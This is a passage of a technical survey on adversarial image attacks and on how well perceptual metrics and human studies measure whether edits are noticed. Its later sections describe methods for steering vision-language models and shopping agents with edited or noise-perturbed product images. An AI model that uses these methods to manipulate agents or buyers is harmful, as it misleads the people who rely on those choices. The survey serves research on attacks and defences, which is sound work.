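| Distance | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
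|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 72.8 | 7.0 |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1 | 32.8 | 73.1 | 7.0 |
| Robust CLIP | 90.6 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 19.0 |
| Robust CLIP, adjusted on NIGHTS | 95.3 | 85.6 | 74.9 | 30.2 |

Robust training usually lowers accuracy, but here it improved agreement with people. Before the training, the same CLIP model matched only 87.2 per cent of the NIGHTS choices. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses faint patterns that mean nothing to people. The improvement also helped to filter images. When an attacker altered sexually explicit pictures by up to 8/255 to make them resemble safe ones, a filter based on robust CLIP still recognised 75 per cent of them as unsafe, compared with 5 per cent for one based on DreamSim.

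Results on the BAPPS dataset are much weaker. Its images differ by blur, noise, compression and similar distortions, which resemble adversarial perturbations more closely than a change of pose does. Under attack, even the best perceptual distance agreed with human judgments only 30 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

These tests, like LipSim's guarantee, concern only small pixel changes that distort a distance. An attacker with a perceptual budget instead wants a large visible change that the distance rates as small. LipSim's inequality does not rule this out, because two very different pictures could have nearly the same list f(x). Croce and colleagues provide some evidence on this point by starting from a grey image and raising the similarity of its embedding to that of a photograph. With ordinary CLIP the result was noise, while with robust CLIP it was a picture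 with the right content. People could easily tell such a reconstruction from the photograph, though, so a small robust CLIP distance is better evidence of shared content than of an invisible change.

### What the LPIPS scores in RAID mean

The *RAID* dataset reports LPIPS and SSIM for its attacked images. The table gives averages and standard deviations over all the images at each budget.

| Budget | LPIPS | SSIM |
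|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 ± 0.13 | 0.63 ± 0.12 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 ± 0.16 | 0.47 ± 0.13 |

A low LPIPS score does not establish that the changes at 8/255 are invisible. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ₁-Distance Predicates* (2025) treats two images as generally similar when LPIPS is below 0.2 and the difference as clearly perceptible when it is above 0.3. RAID treats a lower score as evidence of less measured distortion, but not as evidence that people cannot see the change.

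Caution is justified because the BAPPS judgments used to train LPIPS do not establish a threshold of visibility. People said which of two distorted pictures was closer to a reference, often when they could see both distortions. Those judgments can train a distance to rank images, but multiplying every LPIPS score by ten would leave the ranking unchanged. When Laidlaw and colleagues asked people directly whether they saw a difference, people noticed 39 per cent of L-infinity changes at 8/255, the budget with the lowest LPIPS in RAID.

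LPIPS scores also vary widely around these averages. An image one standard deviation above the mean at 8/255 has an LPIPS of 0.16, while an image one standard deviation below the mean at 16/255 has 0.11. Some images with the smaller budget therefore probably score higher than some with the larger one. All of RAID's images come from optimisation against neural networks, several of which use features from CLIP or from convolutional networks like those inside LPIPS, so LPIPS may be less reliable on them than on ordinary blur or noise.

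Other studies report scores that would be hard to reconcile with a single threshold. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026), one attack had an average LPIPS of about 0.24, the same as RAID at 16/255, but its SSIM was about 0.96, compared with 0.63 for RAID. JPEG compression had lower LPIPS scores than the attack despite leaving obvious flaws in the images. Bezirganyan (2023), in *Can perceptual similarity metrics be used to compare adversarial attacks?*, tested whether LPIPS could put attacks with different kinds of budget on a common scale and concluded that it could not. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine quality measures together because individual measures can disagree and attackers can optimise against them. Agreement among the nine would make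 a large distortion less likely, but it would not show how many people notice the change, because all nine are computed scores.

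## Looking unaltered: colour and diffusion attacks judged by people

The bicycle with the darkened saddle would probably not look edited to someone who had never seen the original photograph. Unrestricted attacks aim for images like this. They don't limit the pixel norm, but people must still recognise the content and believe the image is genuine.

The name is easy to confuse with that of unconstrained attacks, which set no such conditions. Static that a classifier labels as a school bus is a success for an unconstrained attack and a failure for an unrestricted one. In *Natural Color Fool*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) write the unrestricted problem as finding an image x′ such that

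f(x′) ≠ y, subject to x′ being natural,

where f is the classifier's answer and y the correct label. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) adds that the image must stay faithful to the meaning of the original, because an attack that changes the meaning defeats its own purpose. Nobody has a formula for "natural", so each attack uses a substitute, such as an image generator or a library of realistic colours.

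Papers also differ on how visible the change may be. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes large, visible changes that do not affect how people normally view the picture. Yuan and colleagues call their perturbations imperceptible, although they change the colours of whole photographs. In this literature, "imperceptible" often means that a viewer sees no sign of editing, even if the change would be obvious beside the original.

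### Images generated from scratch

One of the first definitions, from *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018), does not involve a source image. O is the set of all images that look realistic to people, and o(x) is the label people give an image x. An unrestricted adversarial example is any x in O for which the classifier's label f(x) differs from o(x). Taken literally, this includes ordinary photographs that a classifier gets wrong, but excludes static and abstract patterns, however confidently a classifier labels them.

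To find such images, the researchers trained a generative adversarial network, or GAN. One network generates images of a requested category from a list of random numbers, and it improves by competing with a second network that learns to tell its images from real ones. The attack then adjusted the random numbers using an objective with three terms. The first pushed a classifier towards a wrong answer. The second kept the numbers near their random starting point, so that the search would not keep returning the same picture. The third rewarded images that a separate classifier still put in the requested category.

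Song and colleagues generated new images instead of altering labelled ones, so they could not assume that the intended labels were right. They had five people label each image, with an option to reject it as not legitimate, and took the majority view. They attacked two MNIST classifiers that came with a mathematical guarantee that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could fool them on at most 35.0 and 5.8 per cent of digits. Both classifiers misclassified all of the generated digits, while people saw the intended digit in 86.6 and 88.8 per cent of them. These results do not contradict the guarantees, which cover only small changes to existing images.

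The generated digits kept their labels more easily than they passed as real. In a second test, people saw a generated digit beside a real one and had to pick out the generated one. They were right 76.8 per cent of the time for one classifier and 78.2 per cent for the other, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. PGD images were easier to spot, at 92.9 and 87.6 per cent, when PGD's budget was large enough to fool the classifiers about as often as the generated digits did.

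### Recolouring a photograph

GANs of the time worked on digits and faces but struggled with the variety of ImageNet. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, started from real photographs instead and changed their colours. Their attack, cAdv, uses an existing neural network that colours black-and-white pictures. This network takes the lightness of every pixel and a few colour hints, which are samples of the right colour at chosen positions. The attack works as follows:

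1. Separate the photograph into lightness and colour, and keep the lightness.
2. Divide the picture into eight groups of pixels with similar colours.
3. Use the colouring network to estimate how predictable each group's colour is. A road is nearly always grey, while an umbrella could be any colour.
4. Take 50 hints from the original photograph, all from the most predictable groups.
5. Colour the picture with the network and compute the classifier's loss for the wrong category that the attacker wants.
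6. Adjust the colours and positions of the hints by gradient descent, and repeat step 5 until the classifier chooses that category and its confidence settles.

Fixing the lightness keeps the altered image close to the original by preserving most outlines and shading, and the hints tie the predictable regions to their original colours. The colouring network also tends to keep colours smooth within objects, but only if the attacker leaves its weights unchanged. When the researchers adjusted the weights and gave no hints, the colours became unrealistic. In one example, a grey road turned blue as the classifier's label changed from "car" to "tench", a fish.

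The largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.448 in one version of cAdv, 14 times a budget of 8/255. Bhattad and colleagues showed people pairs of altered and unaltered images for three seconds and asked which was realistic. People chose the cAdv image 47.3 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected if they could not tell. They chose images from an iterated version of FGSM only 33.2 per cent of the time, even though its largest change was smaller, at 0.347. But the cAdv average hides large departures from 50 per cent in both directions, depending on the subject of the picture. People picked the cAdv image 65 per cent of the time when it showed a merganser, a kind of duck, and 30 per cent when it showed a photocopier.

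Natural Color Fool, or NCF, gives the attacker more freedom. A segmentation model first divides the photograph into regions such as sky, car and mountain. For each of 150 kinds of region, a library holds 20 sets of colours taken from real photographs. The attack picks one set at random for each region and blends them in proportion to area to get a target distribution of colours. It then recolours every pixel by

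x′ = T(x − μ) + μ_target,

where x is the pixel's colour, μ and μ_target are the average colours of the photograph and the target, and T is a table of three by three numbers. The attack tries 50 random targets, keeps the one that most misleads a classifier, and adjusts the entries of T by up to 0.2 to mislead it further. It does all this ten times and keeps the best result.

The formula moves no pixels, so the layout stays the same. The library is a weaker safeguard for the colours, because a single T recolours the whole picture and the sky may not receive the colours that the attack picked for it. The limit of 0.2 also applies only to the final adjustment, after the main recolouring. Yuan and colleagues supported their claim of naturalness with NIMA, a neural network that predicts how people would rate a picture's quality. NCF's images averaged 4.94 for technical quality, against 5.03 for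 the unaltered photographs. However, NIMA scores each picture without comparing it with the original, and a well-exposed, attractive picture can still look edited.

### Attacks through a diffusion model

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise step by step. Stable Diffusion, the model used in the next attack, does this on a latent, a compressed list of numbers that a decoder turns into an image. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, changed the latent instead of the pixels. Their method, DiffAttack, has four steps:

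1. Convert the photograph into a latent and run the last 5 of 20 denoising steps backwards. This gives a slightly noisy latent from which the model can reconstruct the photograph.
2. Denoise the latent, decode it and compute the classifier's loss on the resulting image.
3. Adjust the noisy latent to raise that loss, along with two other terms, and go back to step 2. The researchers did this 30 times.
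4. Denoise the final latent to get the altered image.

Another term spreads the diffusion model's attention for the category name evenly over the picture. The researchers hoped that disrupting one model's recognition of the object would help the image fool other classifiers too. The last term keeps the model's self-attention maps, which capture the structure of the picture, close to those of the original.

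That term is one of two safeguards. The other is reversing only a few steps, because early denoising steps set a picture's layout and later ones add detail. Chen and colleagues tested both with FID, which measures how far a collection of images is from a collection of real photographs in a network's features. Reversing ten steps without the self-attention term gave an FID of 97.9. Reversing five lowered it to 66.7, and the complete method lowered it to 62.3, compared with 57.8 for unaltered photographs. FID compares whole collections, so a low value does not show that any particular altered picture resembles its source or that people would miss the change.

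AdvPP, from *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* by Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), grew out of the penalised attack. If ℓ(x′) is the loss for the wrong category that the attacker wants, that attack minimises c·ℓ(x′) + λ‖x′ − x‖₂². The same preference can be written as a probability,

p(x′) ∝ e^(−c·ℓ(x′)) × e^(−λ‖x′ − x‖₂²),

which is largest where the weighted sum is smallest. The second factor is a bell curve centred on the original image. AdvPP replaces it with a diffusion model that has had extra training on the source photograph alone. Images that this model is likely to produce now count as close to the source, whatever their pixel distance. The original therefore still influences the result.

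ACA, another diffusion attack from 2023, limits how far the latent can change. This doesn't guarantee that the image stays close to the original, because even small changes to a latent can greatly alter the final image, as *SCA* (2024) points out. *SCA* reports an average SSIM of 0.51 and an average LPIPS of 0.60 between ACA's images and their sources.

### SCOOTER: a definition that people can test

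Most of these papers supported their claims with automatic scores or small user studies. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, set out to test such claims on people with enough statistical power to reach a firm answer. They consider an image x with a single correct label that the classifier gets right, and an altered version x′ produced without a pixel-norm limit. It counts as an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

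1. *Same meaning.* The label that most people give x′ is the one they give x.
2. *Success.* The classifier gives x′ a different label.
3. *No sign of modification.* If R is the rating people give for how real an image looks, the average of R over altered images differs from its average over originals by at most a tolerance Δ.

The third condition compares averages over two collections, not each x′ with its own x, so a convincing picture of a different dog of the same breed could meet all three conditions. An altered image also does not have to look like a good photograph. Many ImageNet pictures are old, small and badly lit, and an altered image passes if it looks as real as they do.

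The researchers selected 2,966 ImageNet photographs that each showed one category of object and had no visible edits. They tested six attacks on a ResNet-50 classifier trained to resist changes of up to 4/255. The attacks were cAdv, NCF, DiffAttack, AdvPP, ACA and SemAdv, a simple attack from 2018 that tries up to 1,000 random shifts in the hue and saturation of the whole picture.

In total, 346 people took part online, with 50 to 74 for each attack. They first had to pass a colour-vision test and identify the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered images, one at a time and in random order, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six more images served as attention checks. Because the images were selected at random, people seldom saw both versions of a photograph, so they had to judge most pictures without the other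 version to compare.

### Why finding no difference does not show sameness

If the average ratings of altered and original images do not differ significantly, that does not show that the images look equally real. A small or noisy study can miss a large difference, so an attacker who wanted a non-significant result could get one by recruiting very few people. Suppose that real photographs score 0.4 points higher than altered ones, with a standard error of 0.3. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.2 to 1.0. It includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also includes a gap of almost a full point.

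An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of sameness. Fazlija and colleagues chose a margin of 0.2 points and used a procedure called two one-sided tests. It starts from the assumption that the true gap lies outside the margin, and the data have to rule this out in both directions. For a measured gap d with standard error s, a large study at the 5 per cent level needs

(d + 0.2)/s > 1.645 and (0.2 − d)/s > 1.645.

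The noisy study fails because its measured gap of 0.4 exceeds the margin of 0.2. With s = 0.3, it would have failed even with a measured gap of zero, since 0.2/0.3 is only 0.67. A larger study with d = 0.1 and s = 0.04 passes, with values of 7.5 and 2.5. Its difference is statistically significant but too small to matter under the chosen margin.

The researchers derived the margin from the first three experiments. They drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants and found that a group's average rating of real photographs differed from the full sample's by at most about 0.19. A margin of 0.2 therefore reflects how much ratings vary between groups of people, not the point at which a viewer becomes suspicious.

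### Six attacks and six failures

None of the attacks passed. The table lists them from the smallest gap to the largest.

| Attack | What it changes | Fooled the classifier (%) | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | diffusion | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | diffusion | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | colour | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
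| DiffAttack | diffusion | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | colour | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | colour | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

A failed equivalence test alone does not prove that two groups differ, since the study may be too small. Here, though, the gaps were too far beyond the margin of 0.2 for chance to explain them. Even AdvPP's gap was more than five times the margin, and for every attack the p-value on the failed side was 1.000 to three decimals.

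The most effective attack was also the most noticeable. NCF often spread strong colour over the entire picture, while cAdv left distinct coloured patches. SemAdv, whose greyish tints were subtler, did better than both of its more elaborate successors. DiffAttack smoothed textures unrealistically and damaged written text. AdvPP sharpened edges slightly and deformed parts of the background. ACA effectively produced new pictures that only vaguely resembled their sources and often showed the main object abstractly. People still found these more realistic than the photographs recoloured by NCF and cAdv, which kept every object in place.

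People in the AdvPP and ACA experiments spent about 23 minutes on the study, compared with 18 or 19 for the other attacks. They also trusted the real photographs less, so an attack's images should be compared with the real photographs that the same people rated. SemAdv has a slightly better raw average than ACA, but the gap between the ratings of the attack's images and the real photographs is smaller for ACA.

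The ranking is also complicated by the fact that people rated only images that had fooled the classifier, about 2,700 for NCF and 241 for AdvPP. AdvPP may have succeeded mainly on photographs where a small change was enough, while NCF's results include many that were harder to attack. It would be fairer to compare the attacks only on photographs where all of them fooled the classifier.

A seventh experiment tested GA-DMI-FSA, which builds its images using other classifiers, without access to the one under attack. Its gap was 1.01, slightly smaller than AdvPP's, but it also failed the equivalence test, and only 3.6 per cent of its images fooled the robust classifier. GA-DMI-FSA is a variant of the method that won the 2021 competition. According to Fazlija and colleagues, the winning version was not unrestricted by their definition, because it limited the pixel norm of each image.

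### Automatic scores and GPT-4o as judges

The researchers also scored the attacks with eight automatic measures. Seven compare the whole collection of altered images with the real photographs, and the eighth, TOPIQ, compares each altered image with its original. For each measure, the best attack received five points and the worst none. NCF, the attack most noticeable to people, came first with 31 points out of 40. SemAdv and DiffAttack had 21 each, and cAdv had 19. AdvPP and ACA, which had the smallest gaps in the human ratings, came last with 17 and 11.

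Part of the reason may be that the collections differed in size. The Fréchet distance, one of the measures, tends to come out too high with few images. It was lowest for NCF, which had the most images, and highest for AdvPP and SemAdv, which had the fewest. Collections also score better on such measures when they cover the same range of subjects as the real one. NCF altered nearly every photograph and kept its contents, so it did well on coverage however odd the colours looked.

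Measures that compare each image with its original agreed only weakly with people's ratings for most of the attacks. Fazlija and colleagues computed rank correlations between the ratings and 15 such measures, including SSIM and LPIPS. A correlation of 1 would mean that a measure ranked the images in the same order as people did, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated. TOPIQ reached 0.46 for SemAdv and 0.27 for DiffAttack, but no measure exceeded 0.17 for any of the other four attacks. Part of the reason is that the measures estimate how much an image has changed, whereas people judged whether it looked real without having seen the original.

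GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, came closer. It rated each image separately, using the same scale and nearly the same instructions as the participants.

| Images | Mean rating by people | Mean rating by GPT-4o | Rated on the correct side of 0 by GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.87 | 1.81 | 95.8 |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29.5 |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61.4 |
| SemAdv | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89.1 |
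| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 88.7 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90.2 |
| NCF | −1.69 | −1.50 | 94.7 |

GPT-4o identified most images from four of the attacks as modified but missed about 70 per cent of AdvPP's. On average, it rated AdvPP's images as more likely real than modified, while people rated them as more likely modified. Yet the gap between its ratings of real and AdvPP images was 1.31, larger than the gap in people's ratings, because it was much more confident about the real photographs. A researcher who looked only at the average for altered images, and not at this gap, would have reached the wrong conclusion about AdvPP. Rating a full set of images with GPT-4o cost about $5, against roughly £215 for a study with people. Fazlija and colleagues recommend the model only for a first check, and newer models may give different ratings.

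### A robust victim and alert viewers

CAdv images nearly passed for real in the study by Bhattad and colleagues, but people in the SCOOTER experiment rated them close to "definitely modified". The attack settings were largely the same, with four groups of pixels and 50 hints, but much else differed. The earlier study attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and gave people three seconds to look at two pictures. The later one attacked a robust version and let people look at one picture for as long as they liked, about six seconds on average.

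The robust classifier may be the most important difference. It is designed to resist small changes, so an attack has to make larger ones. Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it a more demanding test. They also tested the images on four other classifiers and found almost no relationship between how many of them an image fooled and how real it looked to people, with rank correlations between −0.16 and 0.08. But all of those images came from attacks on the robust classifier. Attacks on an ordinary classifier might stop sooner and leave fewer traces, and nobody in this study rated such images.

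The researchers ran each attack with the settings its designers had recommended, which usually favour success. Other settings might have made the changes harder to notice. With cAdv, for example, taking hints from more groups of pixels brings the colours closer to the original, but the resulting images fool fewer other models. The results therefore apply to these attacks only as researchers normally use them.

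The participants were younger than the general population, with a median age of 29, and a large share lived in South Africa. They were probably also better than average at spotting edits, since they had passed a test of that skill. The pass mark seems to have had little effect on the results. Adding seven people who had identified only four of the six edited pictures moved the average rating of cAdv's images from −1.67 to −1.65.

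The instructions probably mattered more. The study's title was a question about how good people were at detecting modified images, and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers. Before starting, participants saw examples of edits, including unnatural colours and sharpened edges, which are typical traces of the colour attacks and AdvPP. They scrutinised real photographs in the same way, so general suspicion alone does not explain the gap. But people who know what to look for will find more traces than people scrolling through pictures for another reason.

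The instructions also counted an ordinary photo filter as a modification, so a viewer who thought one of SemAdv's greyish pictures was a filtered holiday photo was supposed to rate it as modified. Many genuine photographs online have been filtered, and a viewer who notices a filter has little reason to suspect an attack.

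## Keeping the item and changing its presentation

Identity preservation is a looser kind of similarity, in which the altered image shows the same particular product, person or place as the original, but the lighting, background or styling may change. For example, a seller can edit a photo of a bicycle so that it appears in a sunny park instead of a dim garage. Anyone who compares the two pictures will see the difference, and many people will suspect an edit, but both pictures can still show the same bicycle.

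An altered image can keep its label and look unaltered but show a different item. If a seller replaces the photograph of a bicycle with a convincing one of another bicycle, the buyer won't get the bicycle shown. A heavy filter can be obvious and still show the same item.

*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) defines identity preservation with a function I(x, x₀), which equals 1 if the image x shows the same thing as the original x₀, apart from an allowed amount of variation, and 0 otherwise. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which variation to allow, which the definition leaves open.

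### An image editor steered by a model's choices

Cherep and colleagues wanted to know which changes of presentation lead a vision-language model to choose one image over another. They searched for an editing instruction p instead of adjusting pixels:

maximise U(Edit(x₀, p)) subject to I(Edit(x₀, p), x₀) = 1.

Edit is an image editor that follows written instructions, here Google's Nano Banana, and U is the value the model assigns to the edited image. The researchers cannot measure U directly, so they infer it from the model's choices. They treat the probability that the model chooses image a over image b as 1/(1 + e^(−(U_a − U_b))), which is 50 per cent when the two values are equal and 73 per cent when U_a is greater than U_b by 1.

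Their main method, called CVPO, works as a running contest:

1. The editor makes two versions of the original.
2. A model compares them under three differently worded instructions, such as "choose the one you would recommend buying". Each comparison takes place in both orders, and a vote counts only if the order makes no difference.
3. A language model reads the reasons for the votes and writes several new instructions for the losing version.
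4. The editor carries them out, and the best of the new versions replaces the loser.
5. The contest ends when the votes are close to even, or after 30 rounds. The average was 17.4.

Two other methods, VFD and VTG, are adapted from methods for improving text. VFD keeps a single best version and replaces it only when a new one beats it. VTG revises the instruction after each round of criticism, but does not require the new picture to beat the previous one. Gemini 3 Flash was the judge in all three methods.

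They ran the methods on 100 images for each of four tasks: choosing a product to buy, a house to recommend, a hotel to book and a job candidate to hire. The job candidates were synthetic people.

### "Exactly unchanged"

Without the identity condition, the search could raise U just by swapping the product for a better one. The instructions therefore included the sentence "Keep the product itself exactly unchanged." For houses and hotels this requirement covered the structure, and for candidates it covered the person's identity. Cherep and colleagues found that the editor generally followed the instruction, so they did not have a model check every edit and reject violations.

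The researchers then tested the finished CVPO images on people. For each task, each participant matched ten originals to their edited versions. Two people judged each of the 400 pairs, and both were wrong on only 11. Ten of these showed job candidates and one showed a frying pan. Two of the errors were probably unrelated to the edits, because the collection contained two nearly identical pans and two candidates who looked like the same person. In their own review, the researchers flagged 13 images in which the identity of the person or item might have changed.

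A matching test shows that people can tell which original an edited picture came from, but it is weaker evidence that the item is unchanged, especially for products. The products came from 20 categories. If the categories were equally common and each set of ten was a random draw, about two thirds of the products would be the only one of their category in the set. A participant could match the only backpack to the only backpack even if its straps, pockets and fabric had all changed, so a correct match may show only that the edit preserved the category label.

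The researchers had a language model summarise the recurring differences between the original and final images, and the summaries suggest that many edits changed more than presentation. Products moved from plain backgrounds to kitchens and gardens in golden evening light, but the summaries also mention changes of material. Houses gained pools, fire pits, pergolas, new siding and altered garage doors. Hotels gained marble tables, fireplaces and skyline views. Job candidates swapped casual clothes for suits and began to smile. The summaries do not give the frequency of each change, so they can't show what share of the images changed the item itself.

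Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between presentation and substance can be unclear. They allow changes to attributes and minor amenities, and accept that some of these could rationally make an option more attractive. A model that prefers a house with a pool is not necessarily being swayed by presentation alone. If the pool is real, the choice may be sensible, and if the editor invented it, the model has received false information about the house.

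### How far the choices moved

The researchers showed pairs of images to 64 people and nine models, all older than the leading models of late 2026. Each pair showed two different items, such as the edited picture of one chair and the original picture of another. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each kind of image won. "One edit" means a simple request to make the item more appealing. The model figures are averages over all nine models.

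| Method | Models: original | Models: one edit | Models: optimised | People: original | People: one edit | People: optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTG | 29.9 | 56.9 | 66.7 | 30.1 | 62.2 | 61.5 |
| VFD | 28.1 | 53.2 | 72.8 | 29.9 | 55.6 | 68.4 |
| CVPO | 28.0 | 55.3 | 70.1 | 28.9 | 58.8 | 66.3 |

A single edit produced much of the effect, and it changed people's choices about as much as the models'. These images therefore differ from the static that a model strongly preferred but that meant nothing to people. The effect on people was largest for job candidates, whose pictures won 14 to 19 per cent of comparisons in their original form and 68 to 73 per cent once optimised. It was smallest for products, whose original pictures won 35 to 42 per cent and optimised versions 48 to 60 per cent.

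People and models chose differently when comparing optimised images from different methods. Seven of the nine models picked CVPO's images in 67 to 77 per cent of comparisons and VTG's in 13 to 21 per cent. Fifty people picked CVPO's images 52 per cent of the time and VTG's 51 per cent. The human study was too small to detect slight preferences, but it would have detected a gap as large as the models'. Past a certain point, then, the search was probably finding changes that affected the models' choices but hardly affected people's.

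As a defence, Cherep and colleagues had a model remove the differences between two pictures before anyone chose between them, again with an instruction to keep the items unchanged. Three passes evened out the models' choices more than one pass did, but not completely, and the models' answers depended more often on the order of the pictures. The researchers' regression results for people imply the following percentages of choices for the optimised image:

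| Task | Before | After three passes |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 72 | 57 |
| Houses | 76 | 57 |
| Job candidates | 83 | 58 |
| Products | 66 | 50 |

This "normalisation" alters both pictures. It moved optimised images back towards their originals, but also gave unedited images some features of their optimised rivals. An honest seller's photograph could therefore acquire a feature the product does not have. The matching test covered only the CVPO images, so nobody has shown that normalisation preserves an item's identity.

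### TRAP and pixel noise

Kang, Yeon and Singh (2025), in *TRAP*, also changed what a picture conveys, but tried to hold on to identity with mathematics instead of an instruction. Their attack starts from the CLIP embedding of an image and adjusts it towards a phrase such as "premium quality". The image generator Stable Diffusion turns the result back into a picture. The attack minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

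- the LPIPS distance between the new picture and the source image;
- 1 minus the cosine similarity between the new embedding and the phrase's embedding;
- the change in the image's "distinctive" features, meaning the part of its embedding that a small network has separated from the part related to the phrase.

The distinctive-features term is included because LPIPS can stay low while colours or structure drift, as long as the textures look consistent locally. Kang and colleagues warn that without this term, every picture of an apple might turn into the same red blob. But the term compares embeddings, not finished pictures, and all three terms are penalties, so a large enough gain on the phrase can outweigh a loss of identity.

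The attack also computes a mask of the regions that matter most, and Kang and colleagues say this concentrates the edits there. In their formula, however, only the mask's average value affects the embedding. A mask with a value of 0.8 over a quarter of the picture and 0.2 elsewhere averages 0.35 wherever that quarter is, so the mask cannot restrict the generator's edits to the background.

TRAP succeeded on all 100 test images with each of three models. Each attack started from a deliberately unappealing picture and counted as a success if the model chose the altered version over three competitors in more than a quarter of 100 trials. Kang and colleagues call the changes imperceptible to humans, but their May 2025 paper reports no test of whether people notice the changes or see the same item in both images.

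Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*, altered product thumbnails with pixel noise of at most 8/255. They used PGD on a collection of CLIP models to move each thumbnail's embedding towards a phrase such as "Best" plus the product category and away from "Skip this". In a separate test of images alone, they added popular search terms instead, such as a material or a brand. With eight products on the page, GPT-4.1 chose the altered item 18.8 per cent of the time, up from 11.8 per cent, and Qwen-2.5-VL chose it 25.3 per cent of the time, up from 6.5 per cent.

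The budget keeps the picture close to the original, so people will nearly always see the same product, perhaps with some noise on it. Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, rather than people, to find the altered item among the eight. It was right 20 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. This is weak evidence about human viewers, whose detection rates at this budget vary widely between studies.

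A later attack on shopping agents, *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026), had a much larger effect on choices within the same limit. Seip and Hein required the image to show the real product and limited changes to 8/255, reasoning that people would either miss the noise or take it for poor image quality. The perturbation draws the model's attention to one product on the page. On average, agents chose that product 83.7 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for an unaltered image among five. The attacker needs full access to the model or to the one it derives from. When Seip and Hein tried TRAP on their product grids, its images did slightly worse than unaltered ones on Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL, so its success in its own tests did not carry over.

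Pixel noise can change how a model identifies an item that still looks the same to people. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* gives an example.

In a 2026 paper, researchers altered a photograph of a watch made of candy until its embedding matched that of an Apple Watch. The shopping agent ChatGPT Atlas recommended the candy watch and described it as "more premium" than its competitors. By contrast, an edit that puts a real watch on a marble table changes the picture for people as well as models but keeps the watch the same.

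### A scratched bicycle in three steps

Suppose a seller has a 224-by-224-pixel photograph of a used bicycle in a garage, with scratches on its frame. The seller brightens the photograph, then replaces the garage with a park, then smooths the scratches away. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that brightening raises every value by 0.1, the park changes half of the values by 0.3 each, and smoothing changes every value in the 200 scratched pixels by 0.08. The table shows the size of each change, measured from the previous picture.

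| Step | L-0 (values changed) | L-infinity | L-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better light | 150,528 | 0.10 | 38.8 |
| New setting | 75,264 | 0.30 | 82.3 |
| Smoother frame | 600 | 0.08 | 2.0 |

The first two steps don't change the bicycle itself, as long as the new light doesn't disguise its colour and the park doesn't make it look larger. The last step makes the frame look in better condition than the one for sale, so for a buyer the picture no longer shows the same item.

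Yet the last step is the smallest under every L-p norm, because it changes the fewest values and each by the least, so any budget that allows the better light also allows the smoother frame. A scratch that differs from the paint by only 8 levels could even be removed within the standard budget of 8/255.

The boundary differs for other items. A new setting is harmless in a picture of a bicycle, but a house comes with its setting, and a buyer who finds a car park where the picture showed a garden has grounds for complaint. The boundary also depends on the purpose of the picture. If the police want to identify a stolen bicycle, the smoothed photograph may still show the right one, but without the scratches that would have helped to prove it. In a matching test like that of Cherep and colleagues, the bicycle would probably pass at all three steps.

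A better distance measure would not solve the problem either. Suppose the seller actually repairs the frame and takes a new photograph in the same position and light. The new photograph could match the edited one pixel for pixel, so both would be equally far from the original under any measure, including LPIPS and DreamSim. Only the new one would be accurate, and someone would have to look at the bicycle to know that.

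## Whether an attack needs to resemble an original

Researchers often justify norm budgets on security grounds. The argument depends on four claims:

1. The attacker has to avoid notice.
2. A person inspects the input.
3. That person compares it with the original.
4. The norm measures what the person sees.

If all four claims hold, someone will catch any attacker who exceeds the budget, so a defender can ignore larger changes. The claim about norms is weak, since people detected from 27 to more than 80 per cent of images altered by 8/255. Whether the other three hold depends on where the input goes and who sees it.

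### A road sign, an upload and a file

Suppose someone puts a sticker on a stop sign to make a self-driving car misread it. Passers-by can see the sticker, but many signs have stickers, and nobody compares the sign with a photograph of the clean one. A black sticker on a white letter changes pixel values by most of their range, far more than the usual L-infinity budgets allow. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, add that a vandal could knock the sign over instead. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. A classifier that resists faint noise but misreads more ordinary signs would not obviously make the car safer.

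Often only the person who uploaded a picture has seen the original. A moderator can judge whether the picture looks odd, as the participants in the SCOOTER study did, but has nothing to compare it with. The uploader may need people to recognise what the picture shows, but doesn't need it to match the original.

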